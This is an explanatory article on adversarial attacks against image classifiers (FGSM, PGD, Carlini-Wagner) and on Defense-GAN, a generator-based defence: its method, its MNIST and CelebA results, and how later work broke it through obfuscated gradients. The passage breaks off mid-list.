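# Generative adversarial networks as a defence of image classifiers against unseen perturbations

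## What is an unseen perturbation, and how might a GAN defend against one?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation and written δ, so a clean image x becomes x + δ. Many defences are built with one attack in mind and fail against an attack their designers did not consider. Some researchers have therefore turned to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. They hope that a good enough model of the images, or of the attacks, will generalise to perturbations that nobody has tried yet.

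The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's prediction. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In the version shown in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a classifier labels the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a perturbation of size 0.007, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

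The definition requires that a person looking at the altered photograph still sees a panda. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes the human annotator in the definition as a second classifier, whose label must stay the same while the machine's label changes. In experiments, researchers don't ask a human about every image, so they limit the size of δ instead and assume that small changes don't affect the true label.

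### Measuring a perturbation

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a grey-scale square of 28 by 28 pixels, hence a list of 784 numbers, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1 (full ink). Two measures of size recur. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

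$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

They can disagree a great deal. If an attacker shifts every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.3, but its ℓ2 norm is the square root of 784 × 0.09, which is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. If the attacker flips a single pixel from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, both norms equal 1. So a limit of 0.3 in ℓ∞ admits a faint grey shift over the whole picture and forbids the one flipped pixel, while a limit of 1 in ℓ2 does the opposite. (Papers also scale the ℓ2 norm differently. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, normalise it by the number of pixels, so their ℓ2 figures are not comparable with the 8.4 here.)

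The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. Budgets on MNIST are much larger than the 0.007 used for the panda image because the digits are almost pure black and white. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and noted that people read the resulting images without difficulty. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance metric perfectly captures human perceptual similarity, and they use the common ones because earlier work did.

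### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the details of any defence, and can compute gradients through both the classifier and the defence. Athalye and colleagues withhold from the attacker only the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters but can still attack the target, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with full knowledge, and submits the resulting images to the target. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, classify black-box attackers by whether they know the distribution of the training data, can query the target with chosen images,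 or have only a record of past inputs and outputs.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sounder but much harder in practice.

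### Three ways to search

The most important attacks here all use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a classifier with parameters θ does badly on an image x with true label y. Training changes θ to lower the loss, and an attacker changes x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

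$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works despite being so crude. If the model has n weights of average size m, shifting each of the n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small, undefended network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, and FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

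Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region around x:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π moves a point to the nearest allowed one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point.

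The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from the other end: it demands an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1.$$

The function f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants, and the constant c sets how much weight this goal gets relative to keeping δ small. The attacker has to search for a suitable c. In one set of comparisons, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, whereas FGSM takes only one step in total.

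The choice of attack can make a robustness figure meaningless. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance.

### Why training on one attack may not help against another

Adversarial training means training the classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

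$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches S for the worst perturbation for the current classifier. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on what the attack found. If the trained classifier's loss is small for every δ in S, no attack confined to S can succeed, whatever algorithm it uses. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so training uses the output of one particular attack in place of the true maximum, and the classifier learns to resist that output.

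The first results of training on FGSM images looked good. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and the error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets a network can overfit to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and show no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is close to linear around each image, so FGSM produces nearly the same image as PGD would, and training on it is reasonable.

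Training on random noise of the same size gave little protection against FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a control, the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, so training on them barely prepares the network for changes chosen to align with its weights.

Training against PGD does much better. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under the 40-step PGD it had trained on, and 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps and restarted 20 times. For some images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that it reached similar losses each time. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their accuracy was far lower on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at 87.3%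 on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence at about the same budget, measured 47% accuracy, and concluded that the original claims stood.

### Three senses of "unseen"

An unseen attack is one that played no part in building the defence. The word covers three quite different situations.

The attack may use a new algorithm within the same perturbation budget, as when a network trained on FGSM is attacked with PGD. The new algorithm searches the same set S of allowed perturbations in a different way, so min-max training should protect the network to the extent that it solved the inner maximization problem well.

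The attack may have a larger budget than the one used in training. S is then larger, and the formula doesn't cover the added perturbations. The PGD-trained MNIST network stayed accurate up to its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that.

An unseen perturbation may also be a new kind of change, such as a rotation, a blur, or a change measured in another norm. Rotating a digit by a few degrees moves the edges of its strokes, so some pixels can go from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A person would still read the same digit, but the ℓ∞ norm of the change is close to 1, far outside a budget of 0.3. Similarly, an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 lets an attacker flip 20 pixels completely, since √20 ≈ 4.47, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 doesn't allow flipping even one.

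Early evidence on robustness to new kinds of perturbation is mixed. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5. Athalye and colleagues, citing other work, note that ℓ∞ training gives only limited robustness under other distance measures. The MNIST result deserves less weight because the network was tested only with PGD, and PGD's failure to find an ℓ2 adversarial example does not show that none exists. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test suite for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and included four attacks of their own design. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training.

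The literature does not always distinguish new attack algorithms from new sets of perturbations. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that an earlier method for adapting a model to "new attacks" had considered only ℓ∞ attacks with different search procedures, which does not establish protection against rotations. If a defence withstands five new algorithms at ε = 0.3, its behaviour at 0.4, or on a blurred image, is still unknown. Likewise, a classifier that copes with blur may still misclassify images found by a better search within the original ℓ∞ budget. About the only safe inference is from a larger budget to a smaller one in the same norm, since a classifier that is robust to every change up to 0.3 is also robust to every change up to 0.2.

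### Why the attacker has to move last

Even a long list of unseen attacks is a weak test if all of them existed before the defence did. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. (Chakraborty and colleagues use "adaptive" for a black-box attacker who chooses queries to the target, which is a separate idea.)

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount, distillation had shrunk the gradients that attackers use by a factor of about 10³⁰, which made the earlier attacks fail but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues point out that an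 attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A defence that claims to handle unseen attacks has to show this even for attacks designed by people who know how it works.

Chakraborty and colleagues found in a 2018 survey that no proposed defence worked against all kinds of attack, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote much the same in a 2025 survey.

### The GAN game

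Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a way to learn a distribution of images without writing down a formula for it. The method trains two networks together. The generator G turns a short random vector z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two have opposite goals in one game:

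$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term is high when D classifies real images as real, and the second when D classifies generated images as generated. Training alternates between updating D to raise the sum and updating G to lower it. Early in training, when D confidently classifies every generated image as generated, the second term gives G almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient early on. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to an attack on a classifier.

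For a fixed generator G, the best discriminator D outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_g is the distribution of generated images. Substituting this into the GAN objective gives a quantity that G minimises only when p_g equals p_data. When they are equal, D outputs one half for every image because it cannot distinguish real images from generated ones.

That result assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. With actual networks, the game is nonconvex in G's parameters and nonconcave in D's, and as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of one failure, in which G maps many latent codes to the same image and loses the variety of the data. This is a practical worry for a defence,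 because a generator that never learned to draw a seven with a crossbar is a poor guide to what a clean seven looks like.

### Two jobs for a generator

A defender can train the generator G on clean images and use its range, the set of all images it can produce, as a stand-in for the set of natural images. The defence replaces each input with a nearby image from that range before classifying it. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) expect clean images to lie close to the range and adversarial ones further away, so that the replacement removes most of δ. They present the method as a defence against any attack. Training involves no attacks, so if their reasoning is right, it should not matter whether the perturbation came from a new algorithm, a larger budget or a different norm. The defence therefore depends heavily on whether the range contains the clean images and excludes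 the ones that fool the classifier.

The alternative is to train the generator on the attacker's side, so that it outputs perturbations instead of pictures. *NAG* (2017) uses a GAN-like framework to model the distribution of perturbations that fool a classifier. A defender can train the classifier on the output of such a generator, which then replaces FGSM or PGD in the min-max formula. This may make the training data more varied, since FGSM gives a single perturbation for each image and a generator can give many. But a designer still has to choose the norm and maximum size of the perturbations, so the classifier trains only on perturbations from a chosen set S. Protection against a new algorithm within the same budget is therefore plausible, but protection against a larger budget or a rotation would need separate evidence.

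## How does Defense-GAN clean an image without knowing the attack?

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image it can find in the range of a generator trained only on clean images, and an ordinary classifier then labels the replacement. Samangouei and colleagues (2018) reported almost no loss of accuracy on MNIST, even against white-box attackers. However, *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal and colleagues, 2017), which was revised after Defense-GAN appeared, reports a stronger attack that cuts Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. The original white-box figures therefore show only how well the defence withstood a few attacks in 2018.

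### Training the generator

GANs are hard to train, which is a problem for a defence that relies on the range of images the generator can produce. Samangouei and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou designed to make training more stable (*Wasserstein GAN*, 2017).

In the original game, with an ideal discriminator, G minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example to show why this can fail. Suppose the real data lie evenly along a vertical line segment, and the generator produces the same segment shifted sideways by θ. The divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so moving the generated segment closer to the real one doesn't lower it. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent can't improve the generator. Something similar can happen with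 pictures, because real and generated images may each occupy only a tiny part of the space of all pixel grids, and the two parts may barely overlap.

The Earth-Mover distance, also called Wasserstein-1, is the least work (mass times distance) needed to move one distribution onto the other. In the example it equals |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other. Nobody can compute it directly for images, but an equivalent form leads to a game much like the old one:

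$$\min_G \max_{D \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[D(G(z))\big].$$

D, now called a critic, outputs a score instead of a probability. "1-Lipschitz" means its scores for two images can't differ by more than the distance between the images. Without that limit, D could make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up all its scores.

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping every weight of the critic to a small range, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do so. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty of 10 × (‖∇D‖₂ − 1)², which pulls the length of the critic's gradient towards 1 at random points between real and generated images. Defense-GAN uses this version. Gulrajani and colleagues tested it by training 200 randomly chosen architectures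 on small ImageNet pictures, once with the penalty and once with standard GAN training. Of these, 147 reached a middling threshold of image quality only with the new method, 42 reached it with both, and none reached it only with the standard one.

Stability matters for defence mainly because it helps the generator G keep the variety of the data. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that G cannot collapse onto a few images when the critic is trained to its optimum. In practice the critic gets five updates for each update of G, so their argument gives some reason to expect that G will avoid collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

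### Searching for the closest image

Once training is over, G stays fixed. For an input x, Defense-GAN looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2.$$

It picks a random z, compares G(z) with x pixel by pixel, and computes how to change z so that the squared difference falls. It does this L times:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta_t \, \nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2,$$

where η_t is the step size. The objective has many local minima, so the defence repeats the search from R random starting points and keeps the best result. The classifier then labels G(z*). In most of the experiments L was 200 and R was 10, which makes 2,000 gradient steps for each image.

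*Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) had already used gradient descent on a latent code to rebuild an image from a small number of measurements. Defense-GAN's search is the special case where the measurements are all the pixels. Bora and colleagues had no proof that gradient descent would find the best code, but it worked well in their experiments. They also added a penalty on the length of z, which keeps the search among codes that were common in the generator's training. Defense-GAN's objective has no such term, so the search can settle on an unusual code if that code reproduces the attacked image more closely.

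The classifier needs no change. A defender can train it on the original images or on their reconstructions, and Samangouei and colleagues tried both. If G represents the data well, the choice should make little difference, which was mostly true on MNIST.

### What the convergence theorem covers

A defence like this needs two things to be true. Clean images must pass through almost unchanged, and perturbations must not.

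The theoretical support concerns clean images. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2\Big] = 0,$$

where G_t is the generator after t steps of training. So the average distance from a clean image to the generator's range tends to zero. The proof takes over the idealised assumptions of the original GAN result, including a discriminator that is optimal at every step. Under those conditions the distribution of generated images converges to that of the data. Wherever the generator has positive density, some z produces x exactly and the distance is zero. The images that G still can't produce are either rare in the data or lie in a tiny region, and since pixel values are bounded, they add little to the average.

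Kabkab and colleagues say that the conditions may be too strict in practice. The proof also assumes that the generator has a probability density over the whole space of images, but a network that maps a short code into 784 pixels has no such density, because its possible outputs have zero volume in that space. Arjovsky and colleagues had given this problem as a reason for developing the Wasserstein GAN. Finally, the theorem concerns the best possible z, which gradient descent may not find.

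For perturbations there is no theorem. Samangouei and colleagues hypothesise that projection will reduce adversarial noise because the noise follows a different distribution from the images on which the GAN trained. What can be proved in general is weak. Let d be the distance from the clean image x to the range, and suppose the search finds the exact closest output to the attacked image x + δ. Then

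$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2 \le d + 2\|\delta\|_2,$$

because G(z*) lies within d + ‖δ‖₂ of the attacked image, and the clean image lies a further ‖δ‖₂ away. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. Even with a perfect generator (d = 0), the bound lets the reconstruction sit 16.8 away from the clean image, when no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart.

The hypothesis is much more plausible for random noise. Bora and colleagues used a code of 20 numbers for MNIST. If the range were a flat 20-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space, a perturbation in a random direction would keep on average 20/784 of its squared length after projection, or about 16% of its length, but an attacker doesn't have to choose a random direction.

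### A range with one dimension

Take "images" of two pixels, (a, b), and ignore the upper limit of 1 on pixel values. Suppose every clean image has equal pixels, and the generator has learned this perfectly, so that G(z) = (z, z) and its range is a straight line. Suppose also that the classifier computes a score

$$s(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - 0.5 + (b-a)$$

and chooses class 1 when s is positive. On the line, b − a is zero and the class changes at z = 0.5. The last term is an accident. The classifier has seen only points with a = b, so its training never penalised it for reacting to the difference.

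The clean image (0.8, 0.8) has a score of 0.3. The score rises with b and falls with a, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 adds 0.3 to a and subtracts 0.3 from b. The attacked image (1.1, 0.5) has a score of −0.3, and the undefended classifier misclassifies it.

Defense-GAN minimises (z − 1.1)² + (z − 0.5)². The minimum is at z = 0.8, the average of the two pixels, so the projection returns (0.8, 0.8), which removes the perturbation. This calculation uses no information about FGSM or the flaw in the classifier that FGSM exploited.

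Now suppose the attacker adds (−0.35, −0.35). The result, (0.45, 0.45), already lies on the line, so projection does not move it, and the class changes. In general, projection keeps the average of the two changes and discards the rest, so an attacker who knows this will use the whole budget to shift the average. From this starting point, the average must fall by more than 0.3 to change the class, so no algorithm can succeed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or less.

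Whether (0.45, 0.45) counts as an adversarial example depends on how people would label it. If they also put the boundary at 0.5, the image has changed class and the classifier's new answer is correct. If they put it at 0.4, the classifier is wrong about a natural image, and projection can't correct the error. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) similarly warns that adversarial examples produced by a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN, since they don't rely on an explicit perturbation.

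In the toy example, the generator's range is a straight line, so the search has a single minimum. A real generator's range is curved and high-dimensional, so the search can stop at a local minimum that isn't the closest match to the input, and some outputs may reproduce part of a perturbation.

### The white-box results

Samangouei and colleagues split the MNIST training set into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, and tested on the standard 10,000 test images. They used four classifiers. A, B and C were convolutional networks, and D was fully connected. The attacks were FGSM at ε = 0.3, a variant that takes a random step of 0.05 before FGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack in the ℓ2 norm. The attacker knew the classifier, the defence and even the random starting points of the search.

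They compared Defense-GAN with two other defences. One was MagNet, from *MagNet* (2017), which passes the image through a trained autoencoder instead of searching for a latent code. The other was adversarial training on FGSM images. For classifier A, which had 99.7% accuracy on clean images, they reported these accuracies:

| White-box attack on MNIST | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | FGSM training |
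|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 21.7% | 98.8% | 19.1% | 65.1% |
| Random step + FGSM | 17.9% | 98.8% | 17.1% | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 14.1% | 98.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% |

The 99.7% appears to be the classifier's accuracy without the defence. With the defence on, another classifier classified 98.6% of clean digits correctly at the same settings. Defense-GAN's lowest accuracy in the MNIST comparison was 91.6%, for classifier B under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

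Samangouei and colleagues used a weak version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran it for 100 iterations with a single value of the constant c, a small fraction of the search that Carlini and Wagner used. They note that the attack can reduce accuracy to almost 0%, but under their version the undefended classifier A still classified 14.1% of the images correctly.

Samangouei and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the defence to work. To attack the whole system, an attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to x, and x affects that output only through z*. Each step of the search for z* depends on the one before, so the attacker has to carry the gradient back through all L steps. They argue that this becomes increasingly prohibitive as L grows, and report that FGSM reduced classifier A's accuracy to 94.7% when L was 25, but only to 98.8% when L was 200. This argument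 concerns the difficulty of one way of attacking and doesn't settle whether adversarial examples exist. Attackers later found ways around that difficulty, as they did with defensive distillation.

### The black-box results

In the black-box experiments, the attacker trained a substitute network on 150 of the test images plus synthetic ones labelled by querying the target, then applied FGSM to the substitute. Samangouei and colleagues tested eight pairings of target and substitute at ε = 0.3. Accuracy ranged from 21.3% to 80.5% without a defence, from 46.3% to 75.7% with MagNet, and from 88.4% to 93.6% with Defense-GAN. Training the classifier on original images instead of reconstructions changed Defense-GAN's accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

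These results have held up better than the white-box ones because the attack doesn't depend on gradients through the defence. They also cast doubt on the white-box results. Classifier A scored 98.8% against an FGSM attacker who knew everything, but 93.1% or 91.4% against one who used a substitute model. A white-box attacker can also build a substitute, so more knowledge should never make an attack weaker. The white-box attack was probably weaker here because the gradients through the defence gave it a poor direction for changing the image.

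### How strong were the baselines?

MagNet's designers defended it under a "graybox" threat model, in which the attacker lacks the defence's parameters. They did not promise protection from an attacker with full knowledge, so MagNet's collapse under white-box attack is little evidence against their claims.

Adversarial training on FGSM images is a weak baseline for a different reason. At a large perturbation budget such as 0.3, it leads to the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues observed, known as label leaking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how training can fail even when it minimises its loss perfectly. A network can reach a low loss either by having no adversarial examples near the training images or by having gradients that make FGSM a weak attack, and nothing in the method favours the first outcome. In the paper's experiments, even undefended models easily classified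 FGSM images made against adversarially trained networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attack. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) calls the resulting robustness "pseudo" and adds terms to the loss to prevent it.

The accuracy of this baseline varies widely, as one would expect. In the black-box tests, FGSM training beat Defense-GAN on classifiers A and C, with accuracies of 96.5% to 98.4%. On classifier B, its accuracy was 20.9% and 11.2%, worse than with no defence. Samangouei and colleagues also trained at ε = 0.15, half the attack's budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell in five of the eight pairings and rose in the other three. So Defense-GAN's strongest advantage over adversarial training here is its consistency across classifiers.

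The Defense-GAN paper does not compare the method with PGD training. Mądry and colleagues reported 95.4% accuracy for their PGD-trained MNIST network against FGSM images transferred from a different architecture at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but PGD training scores slightly above Defense-GAN's black-box range. Unlike Defense-GAN, PGD training requires choosing a norm and a budget in advance.

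### Why searching longer can hurt

One would expect a longer search to help, since it brings G(z) closer to the input. With ten starting points and classifier F (B's architecture without its dropout layers), Samangouei and colleagues found that this was true for clean images only:

| Steps L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under black-box FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
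| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

The search looks for the generator output closest to the attacked image, perturbation included. Its early steps recover the broad shape of the digit, but with enough steps it also starts to reproduce parts of the perturbation. This can't happen in the toy example, because the line contains nothing that resembles (0.3, −0.3). The fall from 93.3% to 90.8% suggests that a real generator can produce images that include parts of the perturbation, and that some of Defense-GAN's protection comes from stopping the search before it finds the closest match.

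More starting points raised accuracy in both columns. With L fixed at 100, one start gave 70.4% accuracy on clean digits and 53.3% under attack. The errors on clean digits presumably arose because the search often got stuck near the wrong shape. Twenty starts gave 99.7% and 94.6%, both better than anything in the table. Extra starts make it more likely that one search begins near the right digit, while extra steps mostly refine the shape a search has already found. *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) reports that searches of this kind typically take hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts, so Defense-GAN is not unusual in needing them.

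### Larger budgets and harder images

Defense-GAN isn't trained for any particular perturbation size ε, so raising ε is a fair test of its generality. Under black-box FGSM on MNIST, classifier F's accuracy fell from 98.6% at ε = 0.1 to about 93% at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey-scale pictures of clothing in the same format, it fell from 88.4% to 51.3% over the same range. Samangouei and colleagues point out that a perturbation of 0.3 makes many of these pictures hard to recognise even for people, so part of the drop is unavoidable. That doesn't explain all of it, since FGSM training kept 73.9% accuracy in one pairing where Defense-GAN kept 58.6%.

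The oddity in the MNIST tables is far larger here. At ε = 0.3, with the same L and R, classifier A with Defense-GAN reached 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 58.6% or 47.9% under the two black-box versions. If the perturbation budget is large enough to confuse people, an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as much damage as one without it.

They also tested Defense-GAN on gender classification with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The images were in colour, at 64 by 64 pixels, and the search had only two starting points. Clean accuracy ranged from 94.6% to 96.5%. With Defense-GAN, accuracy was between 91.4% and 92.6% under white-box FGSM, but only between 74.7% and 82.1% under Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST, three of the four classifiers had lost very little accuracy to the same attack. Classifying such detailed pictures is easy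 with only two classes, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would cope with many classes of object.

### Detection, cost and stated limits

The search also yields a test for attacks at no extra cost. If clean images lie close to the range and attacked ones further away, a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. Samangouei and colleagues flag an image as attacked when

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 \ge \theta$$

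for some threshold θ. The test worked well on FGSM images when L and R were large, and poorly when ε was very small. It has the same blind spot as the defence. In the toy example the perturbation (0.3, −0.3) leaves an error of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, while (−0.35, −0.35) leaves an error of zero. So the attack that gets past the projection also gets past the detector, and an evaluation on ordinary FGSM images would not reveal it.

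On one graphics card of the time, a reconstruction with ten starting points took about 0.17 seconds at L = 50 and 0.68 seconds at L = 200. The starts can run in parallel, so using twenty instead of one at L = 50 raised the time only from 0.14 to 0.21 seconds. Samangouei and colleagues considered this acceptable for most applications. At 0.68 seconds each, processing the 10,000 MNIST test images one at a time would take nearly two hours, while an ordinary classifier needs only one pass through its network per image.

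The Defense-GAN paper reports two practical limits. First, a badly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and GANs were still difficult to train. Second, L and R are critical and may be hard to tune "without knowledge of the attack", although the defence is meant to work without that knowledge. For black-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, the best L was 400 on MNIST and 800 on Fashion-MNIST, but a defender tuning only on clean images would have picked 1,600 for both.

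## How was Defense-GAN broken?

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues cut Defense-GAN's white-box accuracy on MNIST to 55%. In 2019, Jalal and colleagues cut it to 3%. Neither attack differentiates through the search for a latent code, which Samangouei and colleagues had expected to stop white-box attackers because it is so hard to differentiate through.

### The gradient through the search

An attacker who wants the exact gradient needs to know how z*, the code where the search ends, would change if the input x changed slightly. For a single starting point, differentiating the update rule for z gives

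$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\eta_t J_t^{\top}.$$

Here J_t holds the derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code at step t, H_t holds the second derivatives of the squared error, and I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the contribution of all earlier steps by another matrix. If those matrices stretch some direction by 10% each time, 200 steps stretch it by a factor of about 190 million. If they shrink it by 10%, less than a billionth remains.

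Samangouei and colleagues took classifier A's higher white-box accuracy at L = 200 than at L = 25 as evidence that this difficulty protects the defence. But accuracy also rose over the same range of L in their black-box tests, where no attacker differentiates through the search, and it rose both under attack and on clean digits. A longer search gives better reconstructions, which alone could account for much of the white-box rise.

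The random restarts cause a separate problem for the attacker. Defense-GAN keeps only the best of its R searches, so the gradient reflects only how that search's result would change with x. It misses the possibility that a change to x makes a different search the best one, which could replace the reconstruction with quite a different image.

### Masked gradients and their warning signs

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Sometimes a network learns misleading gradients during training, as with FGSM training. Athalye and colleagues call the masking obfuscated gradients when the defence's design makes it unavoidable. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two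 used adversarial training. The attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

They distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because part of the defence isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the pixel to 0.67 doesn't change the string, so the derivative is zero and the attacker can't use it.

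Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random, so a perturbation computed for one random draw could fail on the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over a sample of random transformations t at each step:

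$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

Following the gradient of the classifier's output, averaged over the defence's random draws, produces a perturbation that works for most draws. The defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The third cause is vanishing or exploding gradients, which arise when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, as Defense-GAN's search does.

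Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an evaluation suffers from masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
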